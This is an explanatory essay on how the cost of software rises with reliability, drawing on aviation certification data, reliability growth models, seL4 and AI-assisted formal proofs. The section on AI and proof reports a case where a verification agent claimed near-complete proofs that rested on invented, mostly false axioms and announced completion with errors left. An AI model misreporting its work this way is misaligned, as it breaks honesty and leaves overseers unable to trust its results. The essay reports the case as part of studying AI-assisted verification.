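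The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements that apply before anyone is harmed. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. From 11 December 2027, they must also design products securely, release them without known exploitable flaws and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Aircraft, cars and medical devices are exempt because they have their own rules. Neither European law sets a failure rate. Like DO-178C, the Cyber Resilience Act regulates how companies develop and maintain software, but its checks are far less detailed.

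The United States has no comparable federal law. Sellers can disclaim most implied warranties if the wording is conspicuous, and courts often bar a business from suing for negligence over financial losses that its contract already covers. State law may allow claims for injuries, but courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. In 2023 the Biden administration asked Congress to make companies liable for insecure software and to stop them from excluding that liability by contract, but Congress has not done so.

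Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike tests how far a contract can limit a software company's liability. CrowdStrike says its agreement with Delta caps its liability at a few million dollars. In May 2025, a judge in Georgia allowed Delta to pursue most of its claims, including gross negligence, which could let the airline recover more than the agreement allows.

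## Why would ten times the reliability cost more than ten times as much?

Engineers often say that cost rises much faster than reliability, but they disagree about how much faster. Sifakis writes that multiplying a system's reliability by some factor "may require exponentially higher development costs". He attributes this to "existing empirical laws" but cites none. Google reports from experience that one improvement in reliability may cost 100 times as much as the one before. In *10x/9 Rule*, Ewerlof repeats a rule of thumb from online services that each additional nine makes a system ten times as expensive. He admits the arithmetic is less straightforward for cost than for downtime.

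Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, disagrees with all of them. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "every single nine is the same amount of work". He guessed that his team had gained two or three nines in about five years. None of these claims is supported by cost records.

### What is the cost plotted against?

Suppose the first nine costs $1 million. The table extends each claim to three nines. Google doesn't specify what it means by an "improvement", so the table assumes it means one additional nine.

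| Claim | Second nine | Third nine | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy: the same work for each nine | $1 million | $1 million | $3 million |
| Ewerlof: ten times the cost | $10 million | $100 million | $111 million |
| Google: up to 100 times the cost | $100 million | $10 billion | $10.1 billion |

Part of the disagreement is about units. Each additional nine multiplies the mean time to failure by ten. If it also multiplies the cost by ten, cost is proportional to mean time to failure but exponential in the number of nines, so an engineer could correctly call it linear or exponential.

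A single formula covers most of the claims:

cost ∝ (mean time to failure)^a

If cost is proportional to the mean time to failure raised to a power a, ten times the reliability costs 10^a times as much, which is more than ten times only if a is greater than 1. Ewerlof's rule has a = 1, and Google's figure, read this way, has a = 2. Karpathy's claim doesn't fit this formula. Under his claim, each nine adds a fixed amount to the cost, so cost rises with the logarithm of the mean time to failure, which is slower than any positive power.

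Every claim produces a steep curve when cost is plotted against reliability as a percentage. At $1 million a nine, going from 0% to 90% costs as much as going from 99.9% to 99.99%, so even Karpathy's curve becomes almost vertical near 100%. Lecture slides from Colorado State University require a cost function to rise faster at higher values of reliability, but Karpathy's curve and Google's both meet that condition, so a steep graph of this kind is not evidence that a exceeds 1.

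The theoretical literature doesn't settle the value either. In one early model, *Least-Cost Allocations of Reliability Investment*, unreliability falls exponentially with spending, so each additional nine costs the same. Much later, *Optimal Reliability Allocation with Discrete Cost-Reliability Data for Components* observed that most research assumed exponentially increasing cost functions, although engineers often don't know the function or find it hard to construct.

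Jones, in *High Reliability at Minimum Cost*, a NASA paper, compares several published functions. The gentlest include a rule of thumb from the systems engineer Eberhardt Rechtin, that halving the failure rate takes as much effort as the original development. A nine is about 3.3 halvings, so each one costs 3.3 times the original development, however many came before. One of the steepest, in simplified form, is:

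cost = original cost × exp(F0/F − 1)

Here F0 is the original failure probability and F is the new one. Cutting the failure probability tenfold multiplies the cost by about 8,100, and cutting it a hundredfold multiplies the cost by about 10^43, so no real project could follow this curve that far.

Jones approximates all these functions with the power formula and finds values of a from 0.25 to about 2.5. With those values, a tenfold gain would cost from 1.8 to about 300 times as much. But the approximations hold only for small improvements. For a tenfold gain, Jones's approximation of the steep function above gives a cost factor of about 150 instead of 8,100.

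In Sifakis's examples, aircraft are five nines more reliable than best-effort systems. If each nine multiplied the cost by ten, a program that cost $1 million to develop at best-effort quality would cost $100 billion at aircraft quality, more than anyone has spent on developing a whole airliner. At 100 times per nine, it would cost $10 quadrillion. The comparison is crude, since critical software usually does a simpler job and some of an aircraft's reliability comes from its other parts. Even so, neither multiplier can hold across all five nines. If cost does rise that steeply, it must do so over only a few nines at a time, and the reasons reliability costs money suggest which ones.

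### How much testing does each nine take?

Littlewood and Strigini looked at failure data from tests of a command and control system. Each time the program failed, its developers fixed the fault and continued testing. A statistical model estimated the mean time to failure after each fix. The table has four of their ten rows, with both times in the same units of running time.

| Failures so far | Total test time | Mean time to failure | Test time ÷ mean time to failure |
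|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Between the first row and the last, the mean time to failure rose 3.6 times and the total test time 11.7 times. If cost is proportional to test time, a = 1.9. If the trend continued, a tenfold gain would take about 80 times as much testing. These figures come from one program and one model, but Littlewood and Strigini say they have consistently seen diminishing returns in their own work.

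Some faults cause failures much more often than others, and those faults tend to show up first. As testing goes on, developers wait longer for each failure, and removing the fault behind it improves reliability less.

The IBM researcher Edward Adams found faults in some large systems that each caused trouble only about once in 5,000 years. Suppose a program's only faults are 100 like these. It fails about once in 50 years, and fixing the fault responsible lowers the failure rate by only 1%. To make the program ten times as reliable, the developers have to fix 90 of the faults, which would take about 11,500 years of running time to appear. A company with a million copies in constant use would accumulate that much in about four days, while the makers of a reactor shutdown system never would. The makers of popular software can therefore find rare faults cheaply, but their users have to put up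 with the failures.

In this example the next nine, from ten faults to one, takes another 11,500 years. When all faults are equally likely to show, each nine takes the same test time as the last and fewer fixes. One of the earliest software reliability models makes this assumption. *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (Cusick, 2019) dates that model to 1971. Karpathy would be right, or even too pessimistic, about programs like that. But Adams's data suggest that real faults vary far too much in how likely they are to show for the assumption to hold.

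Butler and Finelli fitted a different pattern to data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of its inputs at first, and on about one in 1,300 after five fixes. On their fitted line, each fix divides the failure rate by about four, so cutting that rate tenfold takes one or two fixes, however reliable the program already is. But each failure takes about four times as long to appear as the one before.

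They calculated what it would take to reach a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour if the program handled one input a minute and testers could run it 1,000 times faster. The program would need about 17 fixes. Finding the last fault would take 42 years, while finding all the earlier ones would take only about 14 years in total. For the other five programs in the experiment, the number of fixes ranged from 7 to 42, and the time to find the last fault ranged from 19 to 66 years.

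Under this pattern, total test time grows in proportion to the mean time to failure, so a = 1. The fit is probably optimistic, because the first two fixes cut the program's failure rate by factors of 9 and 41, but none of the last three halved it. If later fixes helped as little as those three, each tenfold cut in the failure rate would take five or six fixes.

How test time and fixes grow therefore depends on how the faults are distributed:

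| Faults in the program | Fixes for each further nine | Test time for each further nine |
|---|---|---|
| All equally likely to show | A tenth as many as for the last nine | The same |
| Each fix divides the failure rate by a constant factor | The same number | Ten times as much |
| Littlewood and Strigini's data, extended | About eight times as many | About 80 times as much |

The cost implied by the last row depends on where a project spends most of its money. If most of it goes to programmers who fix faults, a tenfold gain in reliability costs about eight times as much, slightly less than proportional. If most of it goes to running the tests, the same gain costs about 80 times as much. Test time costs much less for a program that runs on ordinary computers than for a helicopter.

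Engineers see similar growth in hardware. In the Duane model, a standard description of how equipment improves during testing, mean time to failure rises as a power of test time. NIST's *Power law (Duane) model* gives typical powers of 0.3 to 0.6. A tenfold gain takes about 46 times as much testing at a power of 0.6, and more than 2,000 times as much at 0.3. Littlewood and Strigini's program has a power of about 0.53, near the top of this range.

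In an example from NIST, a system fails eight times in a 1,500-hour test. Its mean time to failure grows in proportion to test time raised to the power 0.437, and reaches 333 hours by the end. If that relationship held, reaching 3,330 hours would take about 290,000 hours of testing, or 33 years on one machine.

Extending such curves is risky. Jones writes in *The abcd Reliability Growth Model* that failure rates often fall for a while and then level off. The National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015) adds that these models generally assume that only the design changes between tests. Early laboratory tests can give much longer times between failures than later tests in other conditions, so combining the two could hide real progress or suggest progress that didn't happen.

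### Paying for tests and repairs

Lee and Long (2011), in *Estimating Cost and Schedule of Reliability Improvement*, put testing and repairs into one cost function. They developed it for military equipment, where engineers run a system, wait for failures and redesign whatever caused them. If every repair works perfectly and the engineers leave no known problem unrepaired, their equations reduce to:

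cost = A(x − 1) + B ln x

Here x is the factor by which the mean time to failure improves. The first term is the cost of running the tests, which rises in proportion to x, as in Ewerlof's rule. The second is the cost of repairs, which is the same for each additional nine, as in Karpathy's.

In one example, Lee and Long use A = 0.0673 and B = 6.45, measured in multiples of the price of one finished unit. The table extends those figures to four nines.

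| | Testing | Repairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First nine | 0.6 | 14.9 | 15.5 |
| Second nine | 6.1 | 14.9 | 20.9 |
| Third nine | 61 | 14.9 | 75 |
| Fourth nine | 606 | 14.9 | 621 |

The second nine costs only a third more than the first, so a team at that stage could report that each nine takes about the same work. But the fourth costs eight times as much as the third. Karpathy's experience at Tesla may come from the flat part of such a curve. Even there it is weak evidence, because he measured progress in years while Tesla's fleet was growing, and failures would have shown up sooner in a larger fleet.

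The formula assumes that failures have many possible causes with differing rates, that each hour of testing costs the same, and that rare faults cost the same to fix, on average, as common ones. A rare fault might well cost more to fix, since engineers may have trouble reproducing it.

The assumption of perfect repairs matters most. When Lee and Long fitted their full model to military programmes, they found that a repair made during testing removed only about 70% of the failures from its cause. Their main example uses 75%, which leaves a quarter of the original failure rate even after engineers have found and repaired every cause of failure. The mean time to failure therefore can't rise above four times its starting value.

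At the same prices, doubling the mean time to failure would cost about 7 units and tripling it about 15. Increasing it 3.9 times would cost about 38, and a fivefold increase would be impossible at any cost. Close to a limit like this, cost rises faster than any power of reliability.

The limit applies to only one method of improvement. Changes made at the design stage removed about 99% of the failures they addressed, which would raise the limit from about fourfold to a hundredfold. Engineers have far more freedom to remove a weakness before the equipment is built. Costs may therefore rise much more steeply for a project that puts off reliability until testing than for one that starts earlier, even if both have the same target.

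### Extra copies

Redundancy can avoid much of this testing. If one unit fails on one mission in 100 and the copies fail independently, each extra copy adds two nines for the price of another unit. The cost per nine then falls, because development is paid for only once.

However, some failures affect every copy. Jones suggests that these common-cause failures may account for up to a tenth of all failures in a new design. The table applies that figure to the same unit.

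| Identical copies | Chance of failure if independent | Chance of failure if a tenth have a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | About 1 in 999 |

Adding a second copy doubles the cost and cuts failures almost tenfold. A third copy costs as much as the second but cuts the remaining failures by only 7%. To reduce failures further, designers have to remove the causes that make all the copies fail together, which means going back to analysis, testing and repairs.

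Jones also derives the cheapest number of copies for a given target, but the formula leaves out common-cause failures. For a failure probability of one in a million with a = 1, it gives about 14 copies of a unit that fails 37% of the time, a design nobody should build. In an earlier paper on life support for spacecraft, Jones concluded that typical common-cause failures cancel the benefit of adding more than two identical systems, and recommended three to five systems of different designs.

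Different designs cost more because somebody has to develop each one. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, groups of three programs failed about 19 times less often than single programs. If three programs cost three times as much to write as one, that is more than ten times the reliability for three times the money. But most of the remaining failures were ones the programs had in common, so there is no reason to expect the same return from tripling the number of programs again.

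Online services also spend heavily on spare capacity. Google offers its internal teams two versions of one storage system. The cheaper version runs its machines closer to their limits, with less redundancy, and may cost as little as 10–50% as much as the other. Google doesn't say how many nines of reliability separate the two, so we can't calculate the price of an extra nine from its figures.

For these services the cost can also rise in steps. Ewerlof lists faster computers, better suppliers and extra pay for on-call engineers (40% in Sweden). None of these is enough at 99.999% availability, which allows only 26 seconds of downtime a month. The developers may have to redesign much of the service so that it recovers by itself, and a step like this might well cost 100 times as much as the one before. Once the automation exists, the next improvement could be cheaper, so Google's figure may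 be accurate for some steps but a poor guide to the whole curve.

### Checking, size and change

The cost of assurance depends on what counts as sufficient evidence. Each extra nine requires ten times as much failure-free testing, so proof by testing costs at least ten times as much per nine (a is at least 1). Aviation regulators don't demand proof by testing. Between levels D and A of DO-178C, the permitted probability of the failure condition falls by a factor of a million, while the number of objectives rises from 26 to 71. Even if each objective cost three times as much at level A, meeting all of them would cost about eight times as much. That is a very small increase for a millionfold improvement in reliability, but nobody has shown that meeting the extra objectives achieves it.

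Sifakis says that making a system larger at the same reliability raises the cost much as making it more reliable does. He thinks that critical design methods work only for systems of up to hundreds of thousands of lines of code. Simple arithmetic supports his claim about cost. If a program becomes ten times longer, with as many faults per line and each fault as likely to show, it fails ten times as often. Its developers have to write ten times as much code and then cut the failure rate by a factor of ten to restore the original reliability. With a = 1, the two effects together multiply the cost by about 100.

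Larger systems also have more combinations of components to check. Ten components form 45 pairs that might interfere with each other, and 100 form 4,950. Designers can avoid much of this checking by keeping the critical part small and separate, which is one reason to use a simple monitor.

Changing a system after it has been approved is also expensive. Sifakis says that aircraft makers buy enough microprocessors in advance for an estimated 50 years of production, because an aircraft with a new chip would not be the product they had certified. Airlines do install new software on certified aircraft, so he overstates the point when he says that these aircraft cannot be modified. But each version needs approval, and engineers have to show again that it is safe. Lee and Long's formula uses a fixed average price for repairs, but a repair to critical software probably costs far more than the same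 repair to a phone app.

A repair can also make a system less reliable. Littlewood and Strigini point out that most reliability growth models assume perfect fixes, although a bad fix could do unlimited harm. Suppose one fix in 20 introduces a new fault that causes a failure every 100,000 hours. On average, each fix then adds 5 × 10^-7 failures per hour. That is much less than the failure rate removed by fixing a common fault, but more than 20 times the rate removed by fixing one of Adams's rarest faults, which causes about 2 × 10^-8 failures per hour.

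Past that point, debugging lowers reliability unless the developers make each change much more carefully. They can check a fix by running the program for a long time and looking for new failures, but then they have to pay for lengthy testing again.

### Where the cost climbs fastest

The early gains are often cheap. Jones notes that designers of new systems sometimes concentrate on performance and neglect reliability. They can then improve reliability a great deal by choosing better components, running them below their rated limits and protecting them from harsh conditions. Products such as cars and computers have already had decades of this work, and further gains are hard. A tenfold improvement could therefore be cheap for one system and almost unaffordable for another.

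For a single design, cost is most likely to grow faster than reliability when many rare faults remain and test time is expensive, when the design is close to a limit set by imperfect repairs or common-cause failures, or when every change needs fresh approval. None of these makes each additional nine cost 100 times the last indefinitely. The claims from Sifakis and Google are plausible where cost rises steeply, and Karpathy's is plausible before that point.

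Designers can often avoid the steepest cost increases by using two different systems that back each other up. With Lee and Long's illustrative prices, improving one system by four nines costs about 730 times the price of a unit. Improving two systems by two nines each costs about 73 times the unit price in total, plus the price of the extra unit. The pair would be about as reliable as the single system if no more than about 1% of each one's failures also disabled the other. Most of the saving disappears if engineers have to show by testing that the share is that low.

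## What do recorded development costs show?

Companies rarely publish what reliable software costs them. One of the few detailed sets of figures comes from a 2009 report for Eurocontrol, in which Rockwell Collins, an American avionics maker, estimated the cost of certifying new aircraft radios. It gave the lines of code one person completes per day at each software level in DO-178B, the standard then in force. The rates are low because they cover all the work on the code, including requirements, reviews and tests. The last column converts them into person-years, assuming 220 working days a year.

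| Level | Limit for the failure condition, per flight hour | Lines per person per day | Person-years for 100,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10^-9 | 3–12 | 38–152 |
| B | 10^-7 | 8–20 | 23–57 |
| C | 10^-5 | 15–40 | 11–30 |
| D | 10^-3 | 25–64 | 7–18 |

A line of level A code costs 5.3 times as much as a line of level D code at the fast end of the ranges, and 8.3 times as much at the slow end. The permitted failure rate falls by a factor of a million, or six factors of ten:

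5.3^(1/6) ≈ 1.3

8.3^(1/6) ≈ 1.4

Each tenfold cut in the permitted failure rate therefore raises the cost per line by 30–40%. If cost is proportional to mean time to failure raised to a power a, these figures imply that a is about 0.12 to 0.15, lower than in any of the functions that Jones compared. Under Ewerlof's rule that each additional nine multiplies cost by ten, a line of level A code would cost a million times as much as a line of level D code.

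### How good are the figures?

The origin of these lines-per-day figures is unclear. *Functional Safety*, a guide from the Swiss engineering firm Solcept, notes that the Rockwell Collins report cites "industry averages" without a source. The report also contains a second model, in which level B software costs 2.2 times as much as level D, whereas the lines per day imply a ratio of just over 3. The ranges for levels A and B also overlap, so a fast team at level A (12 lines a day) writes more code than a slow team at level B (8 lines).

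Consultants give lower figures. In *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits*, Hilderman estimates that level D software costs only 15% more than good commercial software and that level C costs 35% more than level D, with small further increases for levels B and A. The table compares the estimates as multiples of the cost of ordinary software from a company with an organised development process.

| Source | Level D | Level B |
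|---|---|---|
| Rockwell Collins, second model | 2.0–2.9 | 4.4–6.4 |
| Solcept | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Hilderman | 1.15 | 1.7 |

Hilderman's company sells training and advice on DO-178C, so it has a reason to present the standard as affordable. Solcept also sells development work and offers its factors only for rough estimates. Solcept took the numbers in its separate table of hours per line from the Rockwell Collins rates, so the table doesn't confirm those rates.

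For cars, Solcept quotes cost multipliers of 2–4 for ASIL B, 5–8 for ASIL C and at least 10 for ASIL D. The hardware failure limit is the same for B and C and ten times stricter for D. On these figures, moving from B or C to D could cost about 1.3 to 5 times as much, depending on the starting level.

Combining the two Rockwell Collins models gives a rough estimate that level A code would cost 11 to 24 times as much as ordinary code. If ordinary code fails at Sifakis's best-effort rate of 10^-4 per hour and level A code at 10^-9 per hour, each of the five tenfold reductions in failure rate multiplies the cost by 1.6 to 1.9 on average.

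### Why the real curve may be steeper

These calculations assume that software at each level achieves the failure rate permitted for the condition it could cause, which nobody has measured. If level A software is less than a million times as reliable as level D, each tenfold gain costs more:

| How many times as reliable level A really is | Cost multiplier for each tenfold gain |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1.3–1.4 |
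| 1,000 | 1.7–2.0 |
| 100 | 2.3–2.9 |
| 10 | 5.3–8.3 |
| 5 | 11–21 |

From level D to level A, cost per line grows faster than reliability only if level A software is less than about five to eight times as reliable. The service record of airliner software suggests that the difference is probably larger, but no comparable record exists for level D alone.

Cost per line also leaves out much of what makes an aircraft reliable. Hilderman argues that the hundredfold increase in reliability from level B to level A has to come mainly from redundant hardware, which is why level A software costs hardly more than level B. Redundancy can also multiply software costs, as in the A320's ELACs and SECs, which can need up to four separate programs for one job. Four level A programs would cost 21 to 33 times as much as one level D program, or 1.7 to 1.8 times as much for each tenfold increase in reliability.

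Certification adds to the cost of development. Aviation Week's *What Is The Certification Tipping Point?* reported that, for the first time, certification had cost Rockwell Collins more than product development. The article attributed this to the difficulty of getting approval in several countries and the growing integration of cockpit systems. If certification doubled the cost of the four programs, the multiplier would still be only about 1.9 to 2.0 for each tenfold improvement in reliability. Even large omissions change the multiplier little because their effect is spread over a millionfold difference in reliability.

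The rates also omit two factors that are harder to quantify. Designers try to keep critical functions small and simple, so a line of level A code may do an easier job than a line in a phone app. The rates also cover only the first release, not the cost of getting later changes approved, so a customer who wanted aircraft reliability and new features every week would pay far more than these rates.

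### A cost model and a fly-by-wire project

COCOMO II, a cost model that Barry Boehm and colleagues published in 2000, also puts a low price on reliability. They fitted it to 161 past projects. It estimates effort as:

person-months = 2.94 × (thousands of lines)^E × the product of 17 multipliers

The multiplier for required reliability runs from 0.82 for software whose failure is a slight inconvenience to 1.26 for software whose failure could endanger life, so the top rating requires only 54% more effort than the bottom one. Size matters much more. The exponent E is usually a little above 1, and at 1.11 a program ten times as long takes 13 times the effort. Safety work also raises some other multipliers, such as the one for documentation, which can add 23%.

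A Brazilian company used the model to plan fly-by-wire software at level A. The project ran from June 2013 to December 2017.

| | Estimate | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 140,000 | 170,000 |
| Effort in person-months | 1,257 | 1,780 |
| Duration in months | 30.6 | 54 |

The work took 42% more effort than planned, partly because the program turned out longer. With the actual length, the same formula gives about 1,560 person-months, which the work exceeded by 14%. The researchers suspected that the formula doesn't allow for the many reviews and tests that DO-178C requires. But the company's engineers had also rated their programmers and tools "very high", which together cut the estimate by about 40%. Slightly lower ratings would have eliminated the 14% overrun.

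Assuming eight-hour days, the team completed about five lines per person per day, which is within the Rockwell Collins range for level A. This is one of the few outside checks on that range, but it is imperfect because an American supplier wrote the low-level software and it is unclear whose hours the published total includes. There is also no way to tell from this project how much the reliability target added to the work, because the company didn't build the same software to a lower level.

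The team peaked at 55 people during verification, compared with 45 during coding. Verification also accounts for 43 of the 71 objectives at level A.

### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle's flight software was expensive to maintain. In 1996 the magazine Fast Company reported that about 260 people maintained some 420,000 lines of code for $35 million a year. That is $83 per line per year, or $1,000 per line over 12 years, on top of the original development cost. The last eleven versions had contained 17 errors in total.

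Much of this money went on controlling changes. Programmers worked from detailed written specifications, and separate teams checked the code. Whenever someone found an error, the group also looked for the weakness in its process that had let the error through. It could then find similar errors elsewhere in the program and fix them together.

The count of errors is impressive, but it isn't a failure rate, and the Shuttle's 135 missions, roughly 30,000 hours in total, are far too few to show a rate near 10^-9 per hour. NASA clearly paid a lot for very good software, but its records don't show how much it would have saved by accepting software that was ten times worse.

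### When high assurance is cheap

Some projects have achieved strong assurance for far less. The best-known is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system). Its developers proved mathematically that its C code does what its specification requires. *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a post from the seL4 team, puts the cost of design, programming and proof below $400 per line. Pistachio, a well-built kernel from a similar university group, has no proof and cost between a third and a half as much.

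Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* compares seL4's cost with a rule of thumb of $1,000 per line of code for a high level of security certification. By that rule, a conventional process would have cost $8.7 million and given less assurance. The rule is weak evidence because it resembles a figure that Green Hills, a maker of secure operating systems, once quoted for its own kernel. That figure included evaluation and certification, which the seL4 cost does not.

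The $400 figure also excludes tools and libraries that later projects can reuse. With the research included, seL4 took about 25 person-years for 8,700 lines of C, or 1.6 lines per person per working day. The team thought it could repeat the work in under ten person-years, or at least four lines a day. At that rate, a full proof would take about as much labour per line as ordinary level A development. Testing and student projects uncovered 16 bugs in the C code before the proof began in earnest, and the proof uncovered another 144 that these had missed. The original proof did not cover 1,200 lines of assembly and start-up code.

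The kernel's later guarantees took less work to prove than the first, contrary to the usual claim that each gain in assurance takes more work than the last. Klein et al. (2014) report that proving the kernel's code correct took about 20 person-years. Proving that a program can't change data without permission then took 7.4 person-months, because the team could work from the specification instead of the code. Proving that a program can't read data without permission took 40.7 person-months, nearly half of it spent revising the specification and repairing earlier proofs.

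Formal verification takes the most work when software is large or changes. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) cites evidence from seL4 and other large projects that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves, so a statement ten times as long would need a proof a hundred times as long. Adding one feature to seL4 required about a person-year of re-verification. Better programming languages can reduce this work. The seL4 team wrote two file systems in Cogent, a language designed for proof, and verified two functions of one of them. The proof took 0.6 person-years per thousand lines, compared with 1.4 for seL4, though the team warned against drawing strong conclusions from such small samples.

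The British company Praxis used a less demanding method called correctness by construction. Its engineers wrote precise specifications, checked each step with proofs and automatic analysis, and caught most mistakes before testing. The company reported between 7 and 38 lines of code per person per day on five projects. The fastest was Tokeneer, a demonstration for the US National Security Agency, which took 260 person-days to produce about 10,000 lines. Another project, with 100,000 lines, averaged 28 lines per person per day and had about four known defects after delivery.

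Rates of 28 and 38 lines a day are in the Rockwell Collins range for levels C and D, and the defect counts are much lower than in most commercial software. But Praxis chose which projects to publish and had a method to sell, and none of the five projects establishes a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour. They still suggest that careful work can recover part of its cost by avoiding repairs, which a comparison based only on the number of required checks would miss.

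### What AI has done to the price of proof

Bernardi and colleagues report that Airbus improved the worst-case running time of some of its software by 12% using CompCert, a compiler with a mathematical proof of correctness. Until recently, specialist labour was the main obstacle to wider use of such proofs. In 2026, AI agents took over most of that labour on several substantial programs.

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a Unix-like teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of code. AI agents wrote the proofs, while the two researchers planned the approach and gave 6,058 instructions, typically about 13 words long. The work took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions, plus computer rental. Even if both researchers worked every day, their effort came to less than one person-year, compared with about 20 for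 the seL4 proof.

The xv6 proof covers several processors running at once and the details of the hardware, which the seL4 proof largely assumed. The xv6 proof doesn't yet show that programs keep making progress or that they can't spy on each other. It uncovered 11 bugs in the kernel.

Updating the proof after a change also took less work. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated it for 26 new versions of the kernel. The median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two instructions, and the slowest took 12 hours. Most of these changes were much smaller than the seL4 feature that needed a person-year, but if larger changes also take much less work, one of the main reasons for freezing a critical design will weaken.

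*SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) describes a project in which agents also wrote the program, a small JavaScript engine of the kind that runs the code in web pages. One researcher guided the agents, which produced about 6,500 lines of C and 485,000 lines of proof in four weeks. That is over 200 lines of verified code a day, compared with 3 to 12 at level A. The proof shows that the engine can't crash or access memory it shouldn't, whatever program it is given. It doesn't show that the engine's results are correct, which a flight-control program would also need.

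In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) had an AI system construct a new proof for a cryptographic library used by the messaging app Signal. The proof took 11.4 hours and cost $467. Three people had earlier spent five months verifying the same library. Sun and colleagues caution that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because people gave the AI system the top-level specifications, a set of trusted facts and the order in which to prove things.

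In Sun and colleagues' first attempt, the system reported that it had closed 97.1% of the proof obligations, but an audit found that 11 of the proofs relied on axioms the agent had invented, ten of which were false. Another five proofs broke proofs elsewhere. The instructions had forbidden both, but nothing enforced them, so Sun and colleagues added automatic checks that reject such steps. Running the same model without their system cost $1,117, and it reported that it had finished while seven errors remained.

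### Where the savings stop

Proving individual statements is no longer much of an obstacle. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) gave a general-purpose coding agent all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a framework for verifying concurrent programs. The agent proved them all without expert help, whereas earlier systems had proved 12–48% of mostly easier collections. Iris's own proofs are public, so the model may have learned from some of them, but the agent also proved 72 lemmas that nobody had yet ported to a different proof system.

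Large proofs are harder to build from scratch. *SeVerus* (2026) removed increasing amounts of the existing proofs from several projects and asked agents to restore them. The two strongest agents rebuilt everything on three small projects. On an operating system kernel with 153 lemmas, one proved only 47 and the other 42. On the largest project, with 655 lemmas, they reached the goal only when given almost the whole proof. In the successful xv6 and JavaScript engine projects, a researcher steered the agents throughout. On the fifth day of the JavaScript project, the researcher noticed that the agents had chosen a poor method, and they had to convert about 28,000 lines of proof.

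Prices also depend heavily on the model and the task. In late 2025, one of the cheaper set-ups in *VeruSAGE-Bench* proved 56% of its tasks at $0.52 per attempt, or about $0.93 per success. By November 2026, one of the agents in *SeVerus* matched another's score at a fifth of the cost.

There is less evidence that AI lowers the cost of the tests required at level A. The survey *AI-Driven Test Case Generation from Natural Language Requirements* (2026) describes an experiment in which six models wrote tests from 25 requirements. The tests usually ran, but they did much worse on MC/DC, the coverage measure for level A. Some of the models, including ChatGPT-3.5, are now several generations old, so the result probably understates what current models can do.

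A proof also has to start from a correct description of what the software should do and of the machine it runs on. Ebner found two gaps in the agents' model of the computer after asking a different agent to look for weaknesses in the claim. The proof checker couldn't have caught them, because it takes that model as given.

None of these AI projects went through aviation certification, so any estimate of their effect on its cost is partly guesswork. Verification accounts for 61% of the objectives at level A. If it also accounted for 61% of the cost and became free, a line of level A code would still cost two to three times as much as a line of level D code does today. Most of the remaining cost would come from deciding what the software should do and designing it.

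## Can AI systems be held to such targets?

AI agents can now write critical programs and prove that they behave correctly, and the finished code can go through the same checks as any other. A system in which AI makes decisions during a flight or a drive is harder to certify. It learns its behaviour from data, so engineers have no detailed requirements to check its code against.

### Learned software in aircraft

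Nobody can write an exact rule for which patterns of pixels in a camera image are a runway. To build a system that finds the runway, engineers therefore train a neural network, a program whose output depends on a large number of numerical weights. They give it labelled images and adjust the weights until it gets nearly all of them right.

In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe where the existing rules don't work for neural networks. An auditor can't trace an individual weight to a requirement. Structural coverage is also meaningless, because every input exercises all of the network's neurons to some degree. The spoiler rule in a conventional program needed four carefully chosen tests for full coverage at level A, but a network can reach full coverage with one picture even if the network is bad at finding runways.

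A network is easier to assess in one respect, because it makes mistakes often enough for testers to count them. If it misses the runway in one picture in 1,000, a few tens of thousands of pictures will give a good estimate of its error rate. But at ten pictures a second, it would miss the runway 36 times an hour. Designers could make the system wait until several pictures agree, but successive pictures are almost identical, and glare that hides the runway in one will probably hide it in the next. Because these errors aren't independent, designers can't multiply the error rates, just as they couldn't for separately written programs. The estimate also applies only to conditions like those in the test pictures, so if those were all taken in summer, it is a poor guide to errors at a snow-covered airport.

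Regulators and standards bodies are developing a substitute called learning assurance. Engineers define the conditions in which the network will operate and show that the training data cover them. They test the trained network on separate data, then check that it behaves the same on the aircraft's small computers as on the large ones used to train it.

These methods don't yet extend to flight controls. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept no learned component at level A or B. The first international standard for machine learning in aviation, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, stops at level C, where the limit for a failure condition is 10,000 times looser than for a catastrophic one. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee writing the standard, says the cap guards against the uncertainties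 of a new technology. The first edition also covers only networks that are trained on labelled examples before they enter service and don't change afterwards.

The committee received about 1,800 comments on its first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. In late October, EUROCAE's web page for the committee, WG-114, still listed the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December.

EASA's rules are also unfinished. In November 2025 the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released draft guidance on systems that operate with little or no human involvement, and took comments until 12 August. In September, Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) described the agency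 as moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation.

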